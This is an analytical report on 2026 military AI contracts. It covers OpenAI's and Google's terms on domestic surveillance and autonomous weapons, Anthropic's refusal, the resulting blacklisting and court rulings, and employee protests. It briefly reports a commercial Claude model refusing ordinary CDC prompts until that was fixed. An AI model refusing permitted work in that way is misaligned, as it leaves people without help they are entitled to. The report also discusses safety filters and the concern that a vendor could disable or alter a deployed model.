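OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon violated it. Termination would stop further use, but it would not undo any surveillance or strike that had already happened. Tillipman explains that under an ordinary federal contract, a company in a dispute must usually keep working and seek money later. The Pentagon's 2025 prototype deal with Anthropic was an "other transaction", an agreement outside the usual procurement rules, where remedies exist only if the parties negotiated them. OpenAI's classified terms appear to amend its 2025 prototype deal, so OpenAI may also have only the remedies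 it negotiated.

Even the right to terminate a contract may give a lab less power than it appears to. The Washington Post reported that commanders relied so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

A lab also has to find out that a breach has occurred. Amodei told Bloomberg News he did not know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. A company's contractual rights are hard to enforce if its own head doesn't know how its tools were used. Congress may also struggle to find out, because an executive order of 20 November directs federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests about their government work and to withhold communications that officials consider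 privileged.

### Profiling a million phone owners

Suppose a military command buys a year of phone-location records on a million Americans from a data broker. It asks a model to work out where each person lives, works and worships, and whom they meet. An analyst spending one hour on each person would need about 500 working years, so almost nobody would have attempted this without AI.

Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, that US law neither restricts nor prohibits government purchases of such data or the use of AI to analyse them. If a contract allows "any lawful use" with no further limits, the vendor therefore has no ground for objecting to either.

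Anthropic's exception would have ruled the project out. Amodei had given almost the same example, warning that AI can assemble purchased records of people's movements and web browsing into a picture of any person's life. Most judges would consider profiling a million people "mass" surveillance, even if the command argued that a million is a tiny share of the population.

OpenAI's original terms would probably have allowed a military command to buy records on open sale and analyze them to monitor people. The command could say that such records are not "private information", or that its internal procedures made the monitoring "constrained". OpenAI was confident that mass surveillance could not happen because the Pentagon itself considered it illegal, but an agency that thinks the purchase is lawful is unlikely to call the analysis illegal surveillance.

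The March additions change the answer. They explicitly mention commercially acquired information, and the command is deliberately profiling Americans, so on the most natural reading it would be in breach. The additions are a real improvement and came only three days after the original deal.

The command could still say that it was looking for foreign agents and that the profiles of ordinary Americans were a by-product. Since the published text does not define "domestic surveillance", Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" could nullify the prohibition. The command could also argue that "consistent with applicable laws" limits the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, but that argument is weaker because it would make the sentence about commercial data almost pointless.

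The additions would not help the million people if they were foreign students, tourists and undocumented immigrants. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* explains that "U.S. persons" in surveillance law covers citizens and permanent residents, while "nationals" adds only a small group born in places such as American Samoa. Barring the National Security Agency from the system would not help either, because the customer in this example is a military command.

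If The Information reported Google's terms correctly, the company would have little to enforce. The command could assign an officer to review the profiles and call that appropriate human oversight. If Gemini's filter blocked the task, the government could ask Google to adjust it, and Google would have to help.

### A weapon that selects targets

Software on a military server could watch drone video, pick out people to attack and send their positions to armed drones. If an officer approves every strike, even Anthropic's terms allow this, because its red line forbids only systems with no person in the loop. Something close to this was already happening in 2026. According to the Washington Post, Claude was generating proposed targets for the campaign in Iran as part of a system made by the contractor Palantir.

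Under OpenAI's terms, removing the officer is a breach only if a law or policy requires human control. No statute prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren notes in her letter. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that OpenAI's contract cites, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon could decide that a commander meets this standard for a whole day by switching the system on that morning.

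The directive does require senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it, although the deputy secretary can waive this for "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. These checks can stop a badly tested weapon, but they do not guarantee that a person will approve each target.

On paper, Google's wording is the broadest of the three because it mentions target selection, but it is also the weakest because it only states that the Pentagon "should not" use the system this way without "appropriate" oversight. A person who has a second or two to approve each target may meet that standard without using any real judgement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds.

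Military demand for these systems is growing. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and two months later the project's leaders set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### OpenAI's cloud, filters and cleared staff

OpenAI argues that its agreement protects its red lines better than Anthropic's original contract did, because it backs up the wording with other safeguards. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack (the filters and other controls around a model), and employees with security clearances work alongside the military. OpenAI says other labs had reduced their safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies.

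This argument is serious because a filter can block a request before anyone comes to harm, whereas a lawsuit comes afterwards. Tillipman, who is sceptical of the deal as a whole, thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in it.

Running the model only in the cloud prevents the military from installing it on a drone, so a drone that lost its connection could not use it. OpenAI concludes that its model cannot power fully autonomous weapons, which it says need software on the device itself. That conclusion goes too far, as the server in the last example shows. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system, wherever it runs. Keeping the model in the cloud offers no protection against surveillance, because a data centre is the obvious place to analyse a million location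 records.

Filters could help prevent both uses, but detecting them would be difficult. To stop the phone project, a filter would have to detect that the records concern Americans and were bought in bulk. An analyst could submit them one at a time, so each request looked like routine intelligence work. OpenAI's announcement includes no test results showing how often its filters would catch this.

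Cleared staff might notice the pattern if they see enough of the work, but they would also need the authority to stop it. A contract document dated 27 February describes OpenAI engineers who will help government employees use the system, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. This is technical support rather than supervision. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". A section headed "System Oversight" might describe their powers further, but the government redacted all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on xAI and Google, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, so the comparison proves little.

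The larger threat to OpenAI's approach is that the Pentagon may not tolerate it. If a filter blocks a lawful request, OpenAI's discretion over its safety stack conflicts with the Pentagon's right to all lawful uses, and the published extract does not settle which prevails. Hegseth's memo suggests that the Pentagon's right would. Trump's June order goes further, requiring contract clauses that ensure no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a national security AI system. A filter that OpenAI runs and updates on its own servers can do most of those things. The order also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

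The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a Pentagon contract document, released in September, that called for "OpenAI Mission Models", which would be designed for national security work and have "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to that version of the contract.

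OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document containing the phrase was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that the document was not final. The Pentagon then said that no "active" contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. In the 27 February agreement, the section with the same heading is blacked out.

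The evidence, including OpenAI's own account, shows that the Pentagon wanted a model with a low refusal rate, but not that OpenAI agreed to supply one. The request may be legitimate, since ordinary ChatGPT declines to help prioritise targets for an airstrike and so would be useless to an army planning lawful strikes. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks a low refusal rate probably means few or no safeguards. It could also mean that the model accepts ordinary military work but still rejects a few forbidden uses. The government has withheld the text needed to decide between these readings.

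### Should vendors or governments set the limits?

The case for the Pentagon's position starts from democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money or change the law, but nobody elected Altman or Amodei. A company sees only part of a military operation and may be wrong about what is legal or necessary. If it can switch off a system during a battle, soldiers may die because of a judgement made in San Francisco. Amodei himself accepts that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

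Some critics of the contracts share part of this worry. Khlaaf objects to companies deciding which guardrails should constrain a state's use of force. She regards that as the state's responsibility, so her objection applies to strict vendors as well as lax ones.

The government's right to decide what the military does doesn't give it a right to buy any product for any purpose. A company that declines to sell for one use doesn't stop the government from doing the same thing with another supplier, and by May the Pentagon had eight. Google made a similar choice when it withdrew from a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, as Tom's Hardware reported. The Pentagon's case is much stronger once commanders depend on a system, or if every capable supplier imposes the same limit, because a refusal to sell then begins to work like a veto over military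 decisions.

The accountability argument also depends on elected lawmakers having made the relevant choices, but Congress has mostly left gaps on bought location data and autonomous weapons, and the executive branch interprets its own powers within them. "Any lawful use" leaves those decisions with officials who have little direct accountability to voters. The former CIA lawyer would prefer procedural limits, such as a chance for the company to review new kinds of use and withdraw its product from bad ones. That would avoid arguments about what is lawful, but Trump's June order is meant to take that power away from vendors.

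Legislation would address both sides' concerns better than a contract can, because it would bind every supplier and could not be privately renegotiated. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the human-judgement standard into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the bill would also require ways for operators to intervene and records of how systems select targets, and would ban letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The House version gave the Pentagon more freedom. On domestic surveillance, the Senate text was less specific than rival Democratic proposals, so the vendor's contract might still be the only restriction on the buyer of a million location records.

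## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

Of the four labs that signed prototype agreements with the Pentagon in July 2025, only Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. The day after it refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. This designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and it excludes the product from defence work. Anthropic kept its two red lines and sued. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted legally, and Claude remains excluded from Pentagon work.

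### From looser terms to an ultimatum

Anthropic had already loosened its terms considerably for national security customers. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version built for such work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, as it always had. The Pentagon seems to have accepted both prohibitions at first, since it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while they were in force.

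In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two red lines. From December to early March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, emailed each other draft contract language. Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander could reasonably hear it as a demand to ask a supplier's permission during a battle.

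Relations got worse after the US operation on 3 January that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion at length, media reports in the court record said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the operation. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor had "raised material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

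The record doesn't show whether the executive was concerned about Claude's ability to do the job, the operation's legality, or something else. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the use, and nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it took any action, that the company had no objection. This is weak evidence that Anthropic might switch Claude off, though a military customer would understandably dislike a supplier asking such questions.

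Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat implied that Claude was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

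### The refusal and the government's response

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He had offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, about an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "sanctimonious rhetoric", directed the Pentagon to designate it a supply chain risk, and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Read literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which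 supply its computing power and also sell to the Pentagon.

Agencies began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and State Department staff passed on instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has no military role, banned Claude that Saturday.

The formal paperwork came afterwards. On 2 March Michael, who was still negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page memo on the risk Anthropic posed, and on 3 March Hegseth signed the designation. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then issued a memo ordering Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. One court dates that memo to 5 March and the other to 6 March.

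### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in different courts. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a globalised technology industry had left the military open to attack. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 act. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco heard the rest.

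| Government measure | What it did | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Lin struck it down, after the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
| Designation under § 3252, 3 March | Excluded Anthropic from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems | Lin set it aside |
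| Designation under the 2018 act, 3 March | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | The D.C. Circuit upheld it by 2-1 |

Lin temporarily blocked the first three measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the fourth, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. From then on, contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it in other work, and civilian agencies could keep it, the trade publication MeriTalk reported.

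In her ruling of 27 August, Lin found that § 3252 covers covert acts such as hacking, not an open disagreement about contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped the law's safeguards. He had to determine that no less intrusive measure would work, but the record contained no discussion of alternatives. The Pentagon's own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael instead. Lin thought the stated reasons looked like a pretext, because Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the result.

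The D.C. Circuit ruled on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a company that trains its model to behave in certain ways is manipulating the product, even if it means no harm. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in § 3252.

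Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 act lists "manipulate" alongside verbs such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she read the word as requiring the same kind of deliberate subversion. Her reading seems more natural, since few people would say a supplier who openly declines a contract term is manipulating anything. Katsas's best reply is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010, and presumably changed the wording for a reason.

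### Punished for refusing, or for speaking?

The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted, so the difference between the statutes doesn't explain everything. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Trump and Hegseth had attacked its politics and rhetoric while announcing the penalties. The two restrictions had been in place for about two years without anyone at the Pentagon recording a supply chain concern. The government therefore had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, and Lin thought it had not shown this.

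Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for supporting AI regulation. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this finding. On 24 February he was still offering to take no action if Anthropic accepted the term, even though Amodei had published a long essay about AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in January and given the New York Times an interview on 12 February.

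The breadth of the penalties supports Lin. If the Pentagon had been worried only about its contract, it would not have needed to stop the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from using Claude or to forbid contractors all dealings with Anthropic. *National Review*, a conservative magazine, called the label "plain old bullying" in *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. Lin and the D.C. Circuit were partly ruling on different things. Lin was considering the posts and the government-wide ban, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing one narrower exclusion. The most likely explanation is that the refusal caused the exclusion and that anger about the publicity made the punishment much larger.

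Lin's ruling is also only a limited victory for red lines. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, points out that she left open whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are themselves protected speech. She protected Anthropic's right to argue for its limits in public, but left the Pentagon free to replace Anthropic with another supplier.

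The courts also disagreed about whether it mattered that Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations before the designation took effect. Lin thought a hearing might have changed the outcome, because Michael's memo was mistaken about how much control Anthropic has over a model once the military has it. Katsas thought any error was harmless because the Pentagon had sent its evidence on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on 3 June.

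### Could a supplier make an operation fail?

The Pentagon's best argument holds even if Anthropic isn't malicious. A military that builds a model into its operations needs to know the model will work when needed, and the company that trains the model largely decides how it behaves. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behaviour, "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

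Anthropic replied that it has no means of doing this. Once it has handed over a model for the Pentagon's systems, it can't see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It also can't send out updates as a software company would. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The government offered no evidence to the contrary, and its argument changed. Michael still warned in a court declaration of 17 March that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, but in his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk in new versions.

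The revised argument is better than the original. The Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as Katsas put it, so it must eventually install a new version that Anthropic has trained. Tests that would easily catch a model that always refuses some task are less likely to catch one that refuses only rarely, in circumstances nobody thought to try. Government lawyers told Lin that the models are too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate like a piece of hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

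One government agency had already had minor trouble with Claude's refusals. In 2025 the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Nothing suggests that anyone at the agency suspected malice, and the Pentagon had a different version of the model. But the kind of refusal that delays a health official's work could get people killed in a battle.

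The argument applies to every supplier, not just Anthropic. The government conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. OpenAI runs its models for the Pentagon in the cloud and controls the filters around them, so it could probably interrupt a military user much more easily than Anthropic could. Trust was therefore the only thing that set Anthropic apart.

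Distrust was understandable, because a supplier that tells a customer which lawful uses it opposes also reveals something about how it might train the next model. Thayer (2026), writing on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" this creates. But a company planning sabotage would have done better to sign the contract and keep quiet. Lin saw no reason to infer from Anthropic's open refusal that it would secretly poison a model.

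The Pentagon could also have ended the risk by ending the contract. Lin had made this point in March, writing that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Katsas answered that contractors were also using Claude, and that examining every possible use would bring "delay, expense, and uncertainty". This is a fair defence of an exclusion that covers contractors' Pentagon work. However, Michael never mentioned the problem in the memo, and Lin noted that the ordinary rules for barring a supplier already restrict subcontracts.

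### What the refusal cost and what Anthropic kept

The direct loss was small. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, and by the third quarter of 2026 the company was taking in that much about every 26 hours.

The indirect losses could have been far greater, because many companies that sell to the Pentagon also buy from Anthropic. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients tied to the Pentagon, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and has no defence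 role.

These figures come from Anthropic, which had an incentive to make them large, and they mostly describe what would have happened without Lin's injunction. In April the D.C. Circuit found the amount "not fully clear", according to Broadband Breakfast, a telecoms news site. The government argued that Anthropic's growth showed it had suffered no real stigma. Lin reasonably gave this argument little weight, because the injunction was protecting the company while it grew. Still, Anthropic survived the dispute, and its shares began trading in November.

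Anthropic kept its commercial customers and, because of the injunction, its access to civilian agencies. The government also remained interested in Anthropic. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. News reports at the time said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. Officials who seriously feared sabotage probably would not have used a new Anthropic model for national security.

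Rivals quickly took over the military work, starting with OpenAI within hours of the ban. Amodei reportedly called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo to staff. Anthropic's refusal left the Pentagon with plenty of other suppliers to ask if it wanted AI for either of the uses Anthropic had ruled out. But the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. By that account, the dispute was more about who decides how the Pentagon can use AI than about any planned use.

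### Why this promise held when another did not

In the same month, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause development, arguing that less careful labs would carry on. Anthropic could have used the same argument to justify accepting the Pentagon's clause, since a rival was ready to step in within hours, but it did not.

There is a reasonable argument for treating the two promises differently. A pause is meant to reduce the total danger from AI, which also depends on what competitors do. The red lines concerned what Anthropic's own product would do, and the company could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons regardless of what others sold. Amodei also thought Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and rivals offering their own models would not make it more reliable.

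A less flattering reason is that refusing the Pentagon endangered one part of the business, while a pause lasting years would have endangered all of it. The form of the promises also mattered. Anthropic could rewrite a long, complicated safety policy whenever it chose and point to what it had added. Hegseth had asked a yes-or-no question about two named uses, with a deadline, while the press and Anthropic's own staff watched. Anthropic could hardly have said yes and called the result an improvement. Its refusal is strong evidence that it will accept a large loss to keep a narrow, specific promise, but much weaker evidence of how it will treat broader promises that it can revise when it likes.

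### What other suppliers now risk

Until 2026, a company that refused a Pentagon contract term could expect to lose the contract. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, it may also lose its sales to every contractor that would use its product in Pentagon work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier has a $100 million Pentagon contract, sells another $1 billion to such contractors, and expects abandoning a red line to cost it $300 million in lost staff and customers. If refusing costs only the contract, the supplier loses less money by refusing. But a 50% chance of also losing the contractor sales raises the expected cost of refusing to $600 million, which makes giving in the better financial choice.

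The ruling puts most pressure on companies whose products the military's contractors already use, because a supplier with no other defence sales would make the same decision as before the ruling. Henderson predicted this pressure in her dissent, writing that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The ruling also gives suppliers less reason to be open about their limits, because if motive is irrelevant, stating those limits honestly in a contract brings no legal protection. A company that wants some limit in its contract has a reason to choose wording too weak to provoke a dispute, as Google reportedly did, or to avoid defence work altogether. Lin's ruling offers other suppliers little help, because a defence secretary who wants to exclude one can use the 2018 act instead of § 3252.

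When the Pentagon excludes a supplier, it has to replace a product that its commanders may rely on. That was hard in February, when Hegseth himself praised Claude's abilities. It is easier now that eight other companies are on the Pentagon's classified networks, which makes the next threat to exclude a supplier more believable. The ruling doesn't require anyone to sell to the military, though, and both courts agreed that a company's public advocacy on AI safety is protected speech.

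On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also complained that it had received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations, which normally get notice and a chance to respond first under the same court's precedents. Outside groups had filed fifteen briefs in the case, including one from OpenAI and Google employees supporting Anthropic.

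The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. Unless it also reverses the ruling against Anthropic, or the Supreme Court steps in, the Pentagon can go on excluding Claude.

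## Petitions, open letters and unions

In 2026 hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI urged their companies to refuse the Pentagon's terms, as Anthropic had done. Both companies signed, although OpenAI tightened its contract three days later. Earlier employee campaigns had achieved more. Google left a Pentagon drone project after a petition in 2018, and OpenAI's employees overturned a board decision in 2023. The results depended less on how many people signed than on what the company would lose by ignoring them and what it would have to give up to satisfy them.

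### How staff put pressure on a company

A petition has no legal force, so it has to either persuade managers that they are wrong or make their decision harder to sustain. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, who thought staff had never had very direct leverage. The researcher said it came from pointing out a problem and "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough" that they were no longer worthwhile.

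A long list of names shows managers that a complaint is common, and makes it safer for the next person to sign. Senior signatories add weight because they are hard to replace. Customers and possible recruits learn of the complaint through press coverage. The prospect that some signatories will leave underlies all of this, even if nobody mentions it.

A letter signed by a few employees who are hard to replace can worry a company more than a long petition that nobody expects to lead to resignations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people sign a letter and managers expect 3% of them to resign if nothing changes. If each of those 30 people costs $1 million to replace, the company loses $30 million, which it might accept for a large contract. If they are leading researchers who cost $20 million each to replace, it loses $600 million.

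| Case | What staff wanted | Support | Main leverage | Outcome | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract and never build warfare technology | Over 4,000 signatures | Publicity, about a dozen resignations | Google let the contract lapse | The contract was small and about to expire |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Bring back Sam Altman and replace the board | Over 700 of about 770 staff | A threat to leave together for Microsoft | Altman returned within five days | Pressure from Microsoft and investors |
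| Google, Project Nimbus, 2024 | End a cloud contract with Israel | Sit-ins at two offices | Disruption, publicity | Google kept the contract and dismissed about 50 people | The contract reportedly barred Google from giving in to a boycott |
| Microsoft, 2025 | End its work for the Israeli military | Over 1,000 signatures, by the organisers' count | Disruption, leaks, publicity | Microsoft withdrew some services from one unit | A newspaper investigation, Microsoft's own terms of service |
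| Google and OpenAI, February 2026 | Refuse the Pentagon two uses of AI | Almost 1,000 signatures | Solidarity between rivals' staff | Both companies signed, and OpenAI then amended its terms | Customers, press, outside lawyers |
| Google, April 2026 | Refuse all classified work | About 600 signatures, later about 1,000 | Senior signatories, publicity | Google signed | Google's military strategy, rivals' deals |

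### Project Maven

Most Google employees learned about Project Maven from the press in March 2018, months after the company had begun helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Staff wrote a letter to Sundar Pichai saying that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asking him to cancel the contract and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The letter had more than 3,000 signatures when the New York Times published it in April, and eventually over 4,000, or roughly 5% of the workforce. About a dozen people resigned, and hundreds of academics supported the protest.

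On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. She reportedly said the backlash had been terrible for Google. This is good evidence that the protest mattered, since Google had no other obvious reason to give up the contract when it did.

Google gave up little by leaving, though. It had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, although leaked emails showed that some managers hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. Google also didn't have to break an agreement, because it could let the contract expire. And it granted only part of what the letter's signers demanded, since the AI principles it published a week later still allowed other military work.

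The petition changed what Google did with its technology and probably made the company more cautious about defence work for several years, but it did not stop the military from using AI for drone analysis. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the work.

### Google's staff try again

During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask for the same red lines for Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position.

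A larger letter followed in April, when Google was negotiating to put Gemini on the Pentagon's classified networks. More than 600 employees signed it, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, according to L'Orient Today's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*. They told Pichai to reject all classified work, which went further than Anthropic's position of accepting it with two exceptions. The organisers argued that Google couldn't enforce exceptions because nobody there could see how the military used Gemini on a classified network.

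The signatories announced their letter on 27 April, the same day Google reportedly amended its contract. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that a DeepMind researcher later put the number of signatures at around 1,000. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to do so.

### Why the second protest failed

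Even 1,000 signatures were only about 0.5% of the workforce at Google's parent company, Alphabet, compared with roughly 5% in 2018. Low awareness probably explains some of the drop. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the deal or the letter because Google had never clearly told staff that it was negotiating. An internal memo on responsible AI and military partnerships did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement.

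It had also become harder for staff to share information with one another. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had afterwards closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. These changes may have affected the timing of the protest more than its size. In 2018 staff were opposing a contract already in force and had a renewal date to work towards, but in 2026 most of them heard of the deal when it was nearly done, so more signatures would not have made the protest any earlier.

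Current and former employees also blamed layoffs. Alphabet announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, and employees who fear another round have good reason not to sign. But layoffs explain little about DeepMind, whose researchers were among the protesters. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and that its personnel department worries about people leaving. Google went ahead even though some of the objectors were the kind of employees it most needs to keep, perhaps because it judged that few of them would leave.

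By April Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms. It could have made the same kind of argument in 2018, when Amazon and Microsoft were willing to do the drone work. But Google stood out in 2018 for taking part in a military AI project, whereas in 2026 it would have stood out for refusing. OpenAI had already drawn most of the public anger, and the DeepMind researcher thought Google was hoping people had moved on.

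Google could also see that Anthropic, the one company that refused, had been excluded. Google sells cloud services to the military and to many of its contractors, so a similar exclusion could have cost it far more than one contract. Nolan mentions this as an argument Google could make, but there is no public evidence that fear of exclusion decided the matter. Google had dropped its pledge on weapons a year before anyone threatened Anthropic, and had begun rebuilding its defence business even earlier.

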